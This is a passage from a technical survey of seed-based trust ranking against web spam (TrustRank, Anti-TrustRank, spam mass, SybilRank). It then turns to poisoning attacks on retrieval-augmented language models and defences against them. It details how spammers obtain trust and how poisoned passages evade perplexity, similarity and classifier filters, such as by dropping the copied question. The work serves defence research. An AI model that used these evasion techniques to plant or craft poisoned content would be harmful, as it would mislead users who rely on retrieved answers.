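The reviewer had already rejected page 5. TrustRank doesn't use this information, because a rejected page gets no starting trust but can still receive trust through links. An operator could fix this by removing rejected pages from the graph, which here would give the remaining pages the scores in the last column. Removing pages works only for spam that someone has examined, and reviewers will never see most of the spam pages in a real graph.

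Deleting the link also lowers the scores of good pages. Page 3 falls from 0.12 to 0.05, partly because it no longer receives trust from spam page 6 and partly because page 2, which links to it, has less to pass on. Gyöngyi and colleagues read page 2's lead over page 4 as extra evidence that page 2 is good, since page 3 links to it. But some of that lead came from trust that had passed through the spam pages and back to the good ones. With the link deleted, page 4 scores slightly higher than page 2, at 0.125 to 0.117.

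Page 1 scores 0 in both columns. It is a good page and links to another good page, but no other page links to it, and its own outlink doesn't raise its score. It would have scored above 0 only if it had been a seed. After the deletion, the three spam pages also score 0, so the scores alone can't distinguish page 1 from them.

Gyöngyi and colleagues measure how well scores order pages by pairwise orderedness, the share of all pairs of pages in which no bad page scores at least as high as a good one. In the example, TrustRank gets 17 of the 21 pairs right, and so does the ignorant function, which uses the same three verdicts but no links. The example is harsh, though, because one in five links from its good pages leads to spam, while TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to spam. How TrustRank performs depends on how rare such links are on the real web.

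### The AltaVista experiment

To find out, Gyöngyi and colleagues used everything the search engine AltaVista had crawled and indexed as of August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and counted one site as linking to another if any page of the first linked to any page of the second. This made the computation manageable, but one stray link in a comment could count as much as a thousand deliberate ones.

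Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked all the sites by inverse PageRank and took the top 25,000 as candidates. Spam sites were heavily overrepresented at the top of this list. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and so linked to a huge number of good sites. Inverse PageRank is easy to manipulate because outlinks raise a site's score, and any site owner can add them. The researchers removed every candidate that wasn't listed in any major web directory, which left about 7,900. They sampled the removed sites and found very few reputable ones.

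They then examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as good seeds, or one for every 174,000 sites in the graph. The other 1,072 were not necessarily spam, because a seed also had to be controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company. Sites of that kind were less likely to go bad in the near future. Finding the 178 seeds therefore took a review of seven times as many sites, after a first cut that relied on the judgement of the web directories.

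For the test they needed other sites with known verdicts. They sorted all sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each with 5 percent of the total PageRank. The top bucket held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket and checked all 1,000. A random sample of all sites would have consisted mostly of tiny ones that searchers rarely see.

Only 748 of the sites were usable. Of the rest, 96 no longer existed, 56 were empty, 35 were aliases of sites better known under another name, and the reviewer could not judge 43, mainly East Asian sites without an English translation. The remaining 22 hosted personal pages by so many different people that no single label fit the whole site. Excluding these 22 was sensible for the experiment, but they show that trusting a site does not always justify trusting every page on it. Of the usable sites, 613 were good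 and 135 were spam.

Gyöngyi and colleagues then sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes as before. The top five buckets, which matter most to a search engine, contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, nearly 20 percent of the sites in the second bucket were spam, and the share reached 50 percent in the ninth and tenth. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

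TrustRank separates good sites from spam less well further down the ranking. In the eleventh bucket, 31 percent of the sites were spam. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten buckets, its precision (the share of accepted sites that were good) would have been 0.86 and its recall (the share of all good sites that it accepted) 0.55.

As Gyöngyi and colleagues point out, accepting every site would have given a precision of 0.82, because 82 percent of the sample was good. A precision of 0.86 is therefore only a small improvement. The cutoff at bucket 10 accepts roughly 337 good sites and 55 spam sites. It rejects about 80 of the 135 spam sites, but also 276 of the 613 good ones. A stricter cutoff would accept far less spam but reject even more good sites.

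For the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, TrustRank's pairwise orderedness was about 0.95, and it beat both PageRank and the ignorant function at every sample size. But pairwise scores also need a baseline, because a pair of good sites, or a pair of spam sites, always counts as correct. Only about 30 percent of pairs in the full sample contain one of each, so even a function that ranked every spam site above every good one would score about 0.70.

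Gyöngyi, one of the paper's authors, acted as the oracle throughout. The team had looked for an expert at a search company, but none had weeks to spare, so he watched such experts at work and applied their methods. He and his colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. Another problem is that he both approved the seeds and judged the test sites. If he consistently mistook one kind of spam for good sites, the seeds and the test would share the error, and the results would look better than they should.

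TrustRank's most serious weakness is that it gives a score of zero to every site, good or bad, that no chain of links from a seed reaches. These included 13,197,046 sites, or 43 percent of the graph, that had no links from other sites. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up from 2006, addresses the related problem that a small seed set may represent some subjects poorly, so that the scores favor some topic communities over others.

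The experiment supports using TrustRank to certify prominent sites, which is close to the threshold property with a high cutoff. It gives much weaker support for excluding sites with low scores, because a low score often means only that the site is obscure.

### Seed-based ranking in practice

It is hard to tell whether any search engine has run TrustRank as published. Yahoo, where Pedersen worked, patented a related method, *Link-based spam detection*, that ranks results partly by the estimated size of the spam farm pointing to each page, but companies patent many things they never use. The evidence about Google is better and comes from a patent, a leak and a court case.

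Google's patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018) continues an application from October 2006. Like TrustRank, the patented system starts from a set of seed pages, but it bases each page's score on the page's distance from those seeds. It assigns every link a length based on properties of the link and of the pages at either end, then measures distance along the shortest route from the seeds to each page.

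In the seven-page web, with pages 2 and 4 as seeds and every link one unit long, pages 3 and 5 are at distance 1, pages 6 and 7 are at distance 2, and no route leads to page 1. Like TrustRank, the method therefore has trouble with links from good pages to bad ones and with good pages that nobody links to. When a page has several inlinks, TrustRank adds up the trust that arrives by every route, whereas the distance depends only on the shortest route. A spammer who has one link from a good site therefore gains nothing from a second link that doesn't shorten the route.

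SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* made the leak public on May 27, 2024. According to iPullRank's *Secrets from the Algorithm*, Google had accidentally published internal documentation in a public code repository. It corrected the mistake on May 7, but an automated service had already copied the files. In the documentation, Google marks the field "Pagerank" as long out of use and directs its engineers to "PagerankNS", short for PageRank-NearestSeeds, as "the production PageRank value teams should use". The name fits the patent's method well, but a list of data fields is weak evidence on its own, since it gives no weights and may be out of date.

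Better evidence came from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In February 2025, Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim explained the company's ranking signals on a call with lawyers and James Allan, Google's expert witness on computer science. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a court exhibit containing notes of the call, describes PageRank as a single signal relating to "distance from a known good source" and as an input to Google's quality score.

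That score, which Google engineers call Q*, represents a page's trustworthiness. It depends mostly on the site and is largely the same for every query. Kim said it was still hugely important. He had started the page quality team 17 years earlier, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article.

Pandu Nayak, another Google engineer, gave a similar account three weeks before Kim. According to the notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), PageRank remains one factor in the quality signals. Google combines more than 100 raw signals, so a page's distance from a good source is a small part of the calculation. Nayak also recalled that content farms had exposed the limits of an older quality signal based partly on the number of documents linking to a page.

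The US District Court for the District of Columbia cited Kim's description in its September 2025 remedies decision, in which it declined to make Google share its quality measures with competitors. But the court also described PageRank as reflecting the number and importance of a page's links. The classic PageRank formula measures this without a list of good sources, whereas measuring distance from a known good source requires one. The court did not need to resolve the difference, because both versions rely on links rather than user data, which was the point at issue.

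Kim's wording, the field name and the patent are consistent, so Google's current PageRank probably starts from seeds. This somewhat supports the general approach, since a company with enormous resources has apparently used a seed-based signal for years. It is not evidence that Google runs TrustRank. Kim's remark is one sentence in redacted notes, and Google has not disclosed how many seeds it has, how it chooses them or how much weight it gives to distance from them. Google also combines this signal with others, whereas a corpus that admitted documents only by trust score would have no other signal.

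Google's retrieval for language models may rely less on PageRank. FastSearch, which supplies the Gemini app and Google's cloud customers with material for retrieval-augmented generation, is described in Nayak's notes as a demonstration of RankEmbed, a signal based on vector similarity. The notes don't make clear whether PageRank or the quality score affects which passages FastSearch returns.

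## How spammers obtain trust, and the methods built in response

TrustRank depends on the premise that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues called this an empirical observation but published no count of such links. Their test sample can't be used to estimate how often good sites link to spam, because they classed 563 of its 613 good sites as "reputable", a label that required a site to have few or no such links. A site with excellent articles and a page full of spam links would not have qualified.

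The argument for the premise therefore relies mostly on site owners' motives. Spammers get around these with links that the owners didn't add, added by mistake, or were paid to add.

### Ways to get a link from a good site

Comments and unmoderated message boards let a spammer post links directly, and some web directories let site owners submit their own listings. These links are easy to get, but they often share a page with many others and so pass on little trust. On sites that use the nofollow label, they pass on none.

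An attacker who breaks into a site can get a much better link. They can put it on the home page, leave off the nofollow label and hide it from visitors, so the owner may not notice for months. In the web graph, it looks exactly like a link the owner chose.

In a honey pot scheme, a spammer publishes something useful, such as a copy of some Unix documentation, and other site owners choose to link to it in good faith. Hidden links on the page then pass the trust to the spammer's other pages. If the honey pot links only to the target, the target receives α times the honey pot's score, or 85 percent of it. Copying a whole web directory passes on trust less efficiently, because the copy has thousands of links to real sites and most of its trust flows out through them. However, the AltaVista experiment showed that these links can make the copy a leading candidate for the seed set.

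Expired domains keep the links that their earlier owners earned. *Topical TrustRank* warns that a seed list may still include an expired domain that a spammer has taken over. A seed list therefore needs to be rechecked regularly, even if every site on it was judged correctly at first.

A site owner who sells a link knows what it is for. A buyer who understood TrustRank would compare sellers by trust per outlink rather than total trust. A page with a trust score of 0.001 and ten outlinks passes less trust through each link than a page with half that score and two outlinks.

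Some links involve no judgement about the destination. Gyöngyi and colleagues found 37 good sites, belonging to web organizations and internet businesses, that received many of their links from automatic notices such as "Site hosted by Provider X". Another 13 sites, the targets of banner advertisements, had little useful content and owed their high PageRank entirely to automatic links. None of these 50 sites was spam, but they show that a site can have many links without many people recommending it.

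### A limit on leaked trust

Good-to-bad links exist, so it matters how much trust a spammer can extract from them. The TrustRank formula implies a limit.

Let B be the total trust held by all bad pages, and suppose that no bad page is a seed. Bad pages then have no starting trust, and everything they hold arrives through links. Define F as the trust that good pages send along good-to-bad links, before dampening:

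F = Σ t(q)/ω(q), summed over every link from a good page q to a bad page

After dampening, these links contribute αF. The bad pages also receive trust from one another, but at most αB, because they cannot pass on more than they have. Together this gives

B ≤ αF + αB, and therefore B ≤ (α/(1 − α)) · F

With α = 0.85, the bad pages can hold at most about 5.7 times F. The total can exceed F because trust circulates inside a link farm and counts again on each page it reaches. The farm reaches the limit if and only if its pages link only to one another and every page has at least one outlink.

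In the seven-page example, page 4 sends its whole score of 0.15 to spam page 5, so F is 0.15 and the limit is 0.86. The spam pages hold only 0.24 because page 7 has no outlinks and page 6 links to a good page, so trust leaves the spam pages. A competent spammer would link pages 6 and 7 back to page 5. The spam pages would then hold 71 percent of all the trust in the graph, and page 5 alone would score 0.38, three times as much as any good page.

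The number of bad pages does not appear in the limit. New pages start with no trust, so adding them only divides the same amount among more pages. The spammer does gain something from the first extra page. A target that receives all the stolen links and sends nothing back to itself scores αF. If it exchanges links with one helper page, its score becomes

t = αF/(1 − α²)

which is 3.6 times as much. Replacing the one helper with 1,000 gives the same result, because together they return the same amount of trust to the target.

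Under plain PageRank, every page also receives the free constant (1 − α)/N. If n of the N pages are bad, the same calculation gives

B ≤ n/N + (α/(1 − α)) · F

where B and F now measure PageRank instead of trust. The extra term grows with the farm. On a web with 30 million other pages, a closed farm of 1 million pages holds at least 3 percent of all PageRank, and a closed farm of 10 million holds at least 25 percent. Neither needs a single link from outside.

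If a system admits only pages that score at least θ, the limit on B means that at most (α/(1 − α)) · F/θ bad pages can get in. But the limit becomes less useful as F grows, and nobody can calculate F without knowing which pages are bad. A spammer can still raise F by acquiring more links, and having many honey pots may help.

A corrupted seed adds trust without any good-to-bad link. If bad seeds have a share s of the starting trust, the limit becomes

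B ≤ s + (α/(1 − α)) · F

One bad seed among the 178 in the AltaVista experiment would have given s = 1/178, or 0.56 percent of the starting trust. In a graph of 31 million sites, that is 174,000 times the average site's share. A larger seed set is not automatically safer. *Topical TrustRank* used 20,005 seed sites from a Swiss web directory and found that a search company had labelled 95 of them as spam. With equal weights, those 95 would have had 0.47 percent of the starting trust, slightly less than one bad seed among 178.

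### Fake identities in other networks

Peer-to-peer networks and social media have a similar problem. One person can create any number of false identities, known as Sybils, and have them vouch for one another.

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no useful symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which node is which. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake nodes and links. The copy of the top-ranked node then has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric score must rate the two equally. PageRank is symmetric, but TrustRank is not, because it treats the seeds differently from any copies of them.

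Resisting Sybils requires a trusted starting node, but that alone is not enough. Cheng and Friedman also found conditions under which scores that spread from a trusted node resist Sybils. A score based only on the best single path from that node meets these conditions, because an attacker's extra nodes cannot improve the path that leads to the attacker. The distance-based method in Google's patent has the same advantage. TrustRank does not meet the conditions, because the first helper page multiplies the target's score by 3.6.

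SybilRank applies seed-based trust to social networks. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues described it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). The links are friendships, which run in both directions. A friendship between a real account and a fake one is called an attack edge. Trust spreads from known real accounts and stops after roughly log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts. The system then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks accounts by the result.

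A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose the total trust is 1 and there are m friendships. If the real accounts are well connected, trust soon spreads evenly, and about 1/(2m) crosses each friendship in each direction per round. With g attack edges, at most about g · log n/(2m) reaches the fake accounts before the process stops. A fake account with k friends needs k/(2m) to match a typical real account, so only about g · log n fake accounts can rank as high as real ones, however many the attacker creates. The formal bound is O(log n) such accounts per attack edge, meaning the number grows no faster than a constant times log n. For a million accounts, log n is about 20 in base 2.

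Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely to be fake warranted suspension.

Unlike the TrustRank limit, SybilRank's bound assumes that the real accounts form a "fast-mixing" network, in which a short series of random steps from friend to friend, starting at any real account, could end at almost any other. It also assumes that attackers make friends at random rather than concentrating on accounts near the seeds. These assumptions let the bound compare real accounts with fake ones. The TrustRank limit caps the trust that bad pages can hold but doesn't guarantee good pages any minimum, so they may hold even less.

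The web falls far short of meeting the assumption, because many sites have no inlinks and so no trust can reach them. *Topical TrustRank* also examined a general crawl of 65 million pages from January 2001, in which trust from even 194,000 seed pages reached only about a fifth of the crawl. Social networks have a milder form of the same weakness. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath et al., 2010) found that several defences worked by picking out the community around a trusted account, so real people in a separate community could look like Sybils.

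### Topical TrustRank and seed bias

A similar bias affects TrustRank if its seeds come mostly from a few subjects. Suppose a set of m seeds has m₁ on the first topic, m₂ on the second and so on, and that tᵢ is the TrustRank score calculated from the seeds of topic i alone. *Topical TrustRank* uses a known property of these calculations:

t = (m₁/m) · t₁ + (m₂/m) · t₂ + …

If half the seeds are sports sites, the score calculated from them gets half the weight. A spammer who fools one sports site may then get a page ranked above an honest page about image processing. The remedy is to calculate a separate score for each topic and add the scores with equal weights, however many seeds each topic has.

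A small example in *Topical TrustRank* has eight pages, with one seed on one topic and two on another. Page 3 is one link from the single seed, and page 6 is two links from the nearest seed. If page 6 is spam, TrustRank puts the two pages in the wrong order, scoring page 6 at 0.085 and page 3 at 0.060. The equal-weight sum corrects the order, scoring page 6 at 0.152 and page 3 at 0.173.

The main test used about 350,000 Swiss sites, 3,589 of which the search company had labelled as spam. *Topical TrustRank* sorted the sites into 20 buckets, as in the AltaVista experiment, and counted the labelled spam sites in the top ten buckets.

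| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank, 20 topics | 42 |
| Best combination of refinements | 33 |

The best combination split the seeds into 326 narrower topics and kept only the most trusted half of the seeds in each topic. It also gave more weight to seeds and topics with a high PageRank.

The experiment also included ten random divisions of the seeds, into groups the same size as the topics, to check whether splitting the seeds at all could explain the improvement. These left between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top buckets, with an average of 55. All ten left more spam there than the division by topic, but seven left less than TrustRank. Topical TrustRank improved on TrustRank mainly in the top buckets. Across all 20 buckets, it moved spam down only 2 percent further in total.

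These counts leave out the good sites that lost rank. The 2001 crawl gives some idea of how common this was. In a random sample of 148 pages that TrustRank had placed in a lower bucket than PageRank, a manual check identified 30 as spam. For Topical TrustRank, it was 50 out of 164. That is a higher share, but about 70 percent of the demoted pages were still not identifiable as spam.

Equal weights also help spammers in small communities, as *Topical TrustRank* acknowledges. With 20 equally weighted topics, a spammer who gets into the directory under an obscure heading with only ten seeds receives 1/200 of the starting trust. That is about 100 times the 1/20,005 that the same seed would receive in a single set of 20,005 seeds.

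### Anti-TrustRank and BadRank

TrustRank does not use the spam that reviewers find. If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to known spam is probably bad, so distrust can be passed backwards along links, from spam to the pages that link to it. Passing distrust forwards would let a spammer damage any site by linking to it.

Gan and Suel found some support for working backwards along links when they used neighbouring sites to correct their classifier's labels. Judging a site by the share of spam among the sites it linked to improved the results, but using the share among the sites linking to it helped only when they gave less weight to links from sites with many outlinks.

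BadRank, which M. Sobek described in 2002 in an article about a suspected Google penalty, was an early version of the idea. According to Gan and Suel, people in the field believed that some search engines used backward distrust. Krishnan and Raj developed a very similar method, Anti-TrustRank, for a 2006 workshop whose proceedings were edited by Davison, Najork and Converse (2006), *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. It amounts to TrustRank with the arrows reversed and spam as the seeds:

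a(p) = α · Σ a(q)/ι(q) + (1 − α) · b(p)

Here a(p) is the distrust of page p, and the sum runs over the pages q that p links to. Each of those pages splits its distrust among its ι(q) inlinks. The starting distrust b(p) is shared equally among the known spam pages and is zero for all others.

Krishnan and Raj tested Anti-TrustRank on 18.5 million pages from a 2002 crawl of British sites. They had no labels, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a telltale word such as "viagra" or "casino". By this measure, 0.28 percent of the pages were spam. They used the 40 spam pages with the highest PageRank as seeds. About 40 percent of the pages near the top of the distrust ranking had a telltale address, compared with just under 2 percent of the top 100,000. Anti-TrustRank did much better than selecting the pages with the lowest TrustRank scores, calculated from 40 good seeds. The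 spam it found also had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam that TrustRank found, so removing it would improve search results more. Using 80 or 120 spam seeds improved the results further.

The comparison is biased in favor of Anti-TrustRank. TrustRank gives little reliable information about pages far from its 40 good seeds, so its lowest scores were a weak basis for comparison. The test also used the same spam-related words to choose the spam seeds and to measure success. Pages in one casino farm tend to link to each other and have similar addresses, so the method may have done little more than start with the best-known pages of some farms and find the rest. However, spam whose address contained none of the words counted as a mistake, so the true share of spam may have been higher.

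Links from good pages to bad ones are a problem for this method too, because they pass distrust back to the good pages. The table shows the method applied to the seven-page web, with page 5, which the reviewer rejected, as the only spam seed.

| Page | Status | Trust | Distrust | Trust minus distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0.000 | 0.065 | −0.065 |
| 2 | good, trusted seed | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.026 |
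| 3 | good | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 4 | good, trusted seed | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| 5 | spam, distrusted seed | 0.128 | 0.173 | −0.045 |
| 6 | spam | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 7 | spam | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.055 |

Page 4 has one careless link and receives more than five times as much distrust as spam page 6. Page 2, which links only to good pages, receives even more. Page 7 is spam but has no outlinks, so distrust can't reach it, just as trust can't reach page 1. A graph this small exaggerates the problem, but spammers can deliberately create the same conditions. They can keep new spam pages free of distrust by not linking to known spam, and they can damage a competitor's site by posting a comment there that links to known spam.

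### Spam mass

Both trust and distrust scores have difficulty with obscure sites. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* by looking for pages that are prominent without being trusted. They calculate a page's ordinary PageRank, r(p), and then a second version, r⁺(p), in which only a core of known good sites receives starting credit. The relative spam mass is the share of the PageRank that the good core does not explain:

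m(p) = (r(p) − r⁺(p))/r(p)

The method scales up the core's starting credit so that it represents the good part of the whole web. It flags a page only if both its PageRank and its spam mass are high. An honest page with no inlinks has a spam mass of 1, but its PageRank is too low to be flagged. The target of the 1,000-page farm in the earlier example also has a spam mass of 1, because no good site links to the farm, but the target's PageRank is at least 460 times the average. In tests on Yahoo's graph of hosts, the method identified tens of thousands of sites that benefited heavily from link spam.

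Spam mass therefore avoids TrustRank's error of treating obscure sites like spam, at least for detection, but only because it isn't used to judge obscure sites at all. It also depends on a core that covers the whole web. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues used a core of about half a million hosts, yet prominent and legitimate communities with few links from it, including Alibaba's sites and Brazilian blogs, still had a high spam mass. Stolen links cause the opposite error. If a spammer doubles a target's PageRank with links from sites whose PageRank comes from the core, the target's spam mass falls from 1 to about one half, and it may drop below the cutoff just as the target becomes more prominent.

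### Using trust and distrust together

The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract the distrust score from the trust score, perhaps after weighting each. Wu, Goel and Davison tried this in *Propagating Trust and Distrust to Demote Web Spam* (2006) and found that it demoted more spam sites than trust alone.

The subtraction does not always help. In the last column of the table, page 5 drops below three of the four good pages, as it should. But spam page 7 now ranks above every good page except page 3, and page 1 ranks last. Trust alone put 17 of the 21 pairs of pages in an acceptable order, but the subtraction puts only 14 in an acceptable order.

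Much of the damage comes from letting distrust pass through pages that a reviewer has already approved. If pages 2 and 4 could neither receive distrust nor pass it on, only page 5 would have any, and the subtraction would get 19 of the 21 pairs right. The two remaining errors would be ranking spam pages 6 and 7 above page 1. Kolda and Procopio (2009), in *Generalized BadRank with Graduated Trust*, build knowledge of trusted sites into the BadRank calculation and modify it to guarantee that repeated rounds settle on final scores. Their test on WEBSPAM-UK2007, a public collection of labelled British sites, gave statistically significant evidence that the method helps to detect spam.

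In *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that earlier methods pass on trust and distrust without regard to the page receiving them. TrustRank, for example, sends equal shares of trust to a respected newspaper and a casino page if the same page links to both. Their method gives each page a trust score and a distrust score, and a high score of one kind reduces how much of the other the page receives. This reduces the trust that leaks from good pages to bad ones, even if the links between them remain.

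The protection works only if some distrust has reached the bad page. A spammer can register a new domain, avoid linking to known spam, and obtain one link from a trusted site. The new page then has trust and no distrust, like a newly discovered good page. None of these methods can distinguish the two using links alone, so someone has to look at the page.

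## Poisoned passages and the limits of judging a text by its wording

People can often recognise web spam by looking at the page, but a poisoned passage can be a single well-written paragraph with one wrong fact. Whether a defence can detect it from its text depends largely on how the attacker wrote it.

### The two conditions of an attack

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the passage is among the k passages the system fetches for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the passage.

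The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank high but contain no answer, and a persuasive false paragraph might rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. In the simplest version, the first part is the question itself.

With five such passages per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the test questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search queries that comes with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The rate was 99 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and 91 percent on MS MARCO, which uses web pages. The attacker needed no access to the retriever or the model. When tested on 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a poisoned passage for 0.3 percent of them and changed none of its answers,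 so an operator who tried it out with ordinary questions would not notice the attack.

Later attacks use fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack still succeeded 86 to 98 percent of the time on the same three collections. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that the one-passage setting is more realistic because an attacker may be able to plant one text but not several coordinated ones.

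The wording of poisoned passages has also become plainer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false claim as an update to older information rather than as an instruction to the model. This is hard to defend against because a genuine correction also contradicts older documents.

A single poisoned passage doesn't always succeed. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested their defence by planting one PoisonedRAG passage per question. Without any defence, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 24 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the collection, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 70 to 81 percent of the time.

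### Three kinds of bad passage

Poisoned passages fall into three broad kinds: machine-optimized strings, hidden instructions, and plain false statements. A program produces a machine-optimized string by swapping words or characters until the text's vector is close to the question's, and the result often reads as gibberish. A hidden instruction is an instruction to the model, placed in the passage, about what to answer or do. A plain false statement is ordinary prose that is untrue. The simplest version of PoisonedRAG uses plain false statements, with the question added at the front.

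A common check is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n words,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish scores much higher than normal prose.

Perplexity works well for detecting machine-optimized strings. In tests for *MIRAGE* (2025), the median log-perplexity of one such attack was close to 5, compared with about 1 for ordinary documents. Many hidden instructions also have high perplexity. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports an average of 154.1 for malicious documents and 46.6 for clean ones in FiQA, a collection of financial texts. But its experiments also showed that an attacker can remove the difference without changing the meaning of the text.

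Perplexity can do worse than chance at detecting plain false statements. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. *ADMIT* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.23 for fluent passages written to mislead fact-checking systems. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports 0.197 on FiQA, where the poisoned passages were smoother than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1. Zou and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, but their result is weaker evidence because the scoring model they name, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and cannot assign probabilities.

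An AUC near 0.2 is still informative, since a defender could reverse the test and reject unusually smooth text, but that would remove some of the best-written genuine passages. The direction also varies between collections. On HotpotQA, the same attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* had an AUC of 0.760.

Entry screening is also difficult because poisoned passages are rare. Suppose a check catches every poisoned passage and wrongly flags only 1 percent of genuine ones. On NQ, it would flag about 26,800 genuine passages. If an attacker added five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions, the check would flag those 500 as well, and 98 percent of all flagged passages would be genuine.

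A language model can also classify each document as safe or poisoned. In the *MIRAGE* tests, GPT-4o mini caught up to 100 percent of the documents from cruder attacks, which altered individual words or openly injected text, but it classified fluent false passages as safe. Removing exact duplicates made no difference to PoisonedRAG's success, because a model had written each passage separately and no two were identical.

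### Why a false statement can look normal

Mohanty and colleagues explain these failures by saying that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures". For example, one test question in PoisonedRAG is how many square feet a basketball court covers. The right answer is 4,700 and the attacker's is 5,000, but a sentence is equally fluent and grammatical with either number. A retriever may hardly distinguish the two sentences either. Mohanty and colleagues cite experiments in which edits such as changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 left a document's vector almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

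The argument holds even for a perfect reader of style. Any check that reads only the passage d computes some score f(d), but the truth of d also depends on the world. A sentence that names a company's chief executive becomes false when that person resigns, but its wording stays the same, and so does its score. No choice of f can be right both before and after the resignation. A reliable check needs evidence from outside the passage, such as other documents, the passage's provenance, or what a model learned in training.

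This proves that some false passages can't be detected from their wording, but not how many real attacks use such passages. The retrieval condition requires a planted passage to resemble the question, and several passages making the same claim will tend to resemble one another. *InceptionRAG* (2026) similarly argues that earlier attacks leave detectable traces because they put the whole false answer in one document and tie it explicitly to the question.

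### Similarity to the question

In a November 2026 stress test, Sung and colleagues examined the first of these traces. Their planted documents reached the top ten mainly because they contained the question. Adding the attacker's text made almost no difference on SciFact, and on NFCorpus it somewhat weakened the attack for most retrievers. The planted documents also pushed relevant ones down. Ranking quality fell by 40 to 62 percent as measured by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top. With hybrid retrieval, though, about 55 percent of SciFact questions had at least one relevant document in the top ten alongside the planted ones.

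They then tried an obvious filter, which rejects any document that contains nearly all of the question's words, with rare words counting for more. At a threshold of 95 percent, it removed every planted document that copied the full question. When there was no attack, the filter lowered ranking quality slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus questions have only about 2.5 usable words on average, so a genuine document can easily contain them all.

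If the attacker uses only four words from the question, the filter has to be much stricter. A threshold of 40 percent kept planted documents out of the top ten for about 95 percent of SciFact questions and nearly all NFCorpus questions. But it also cut ranking quality on clean data to 0.082 for SciFact and 0.065 for NFCorpus, which makes the search nearly useless. Quality drops because the retriever finds good evidence by its resemblance to the question.

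Some published defences depend on the copied question more than their reported results suggest. One is RAGuard, described in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It splits a passage in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, on the theory that poisoned text is unevenly fluent. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt RAGuard and tested it on Zou and colleagues' NQ passages. It missed 19 percent of them with the question in place and 76 percent after Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question. The retriever still found 93 percent of the shortened passages in a corpus of about 24,000 documents.

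Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used passages that contained the question, and five others used passages that stood out in another way, such as length or repeated text. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the defence rejected genuine passages at its working setting.

Mohanty and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system, TriShieldRAG. It screens documents on entry, reorders the retrieved ones by a trust score, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. Against the original PoisonedRAG passages on NQ, it cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 percent, and the entry screen accounted for nearly all of that reduction. The researchers then left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. The screen admitted all 500 documents, and the attack succeeded 62 percent of the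 time, compared with 56 percent for a system with no defence.

The later stages made things worse by ranking the poisoned passages above the genuine ones and discarding genuine evidence. The vote did not help either, because the three models received the same passages and their errors weren't independent. When all five retrieved passages were poisoned, the models' average agreement reached its highest level, 0.96, and 99 percent of the answers were the attacker's.

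### Similarity between passages

TrustRAG, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, first looks for poisoned passages by their resemblance to each other. It sorts the retrieved passages' vectors into two clusters and checks for one that is suspiciously tight. It then measures word overlap within that cluster to avoid discarding several genuine passages because of one poisoned passage.

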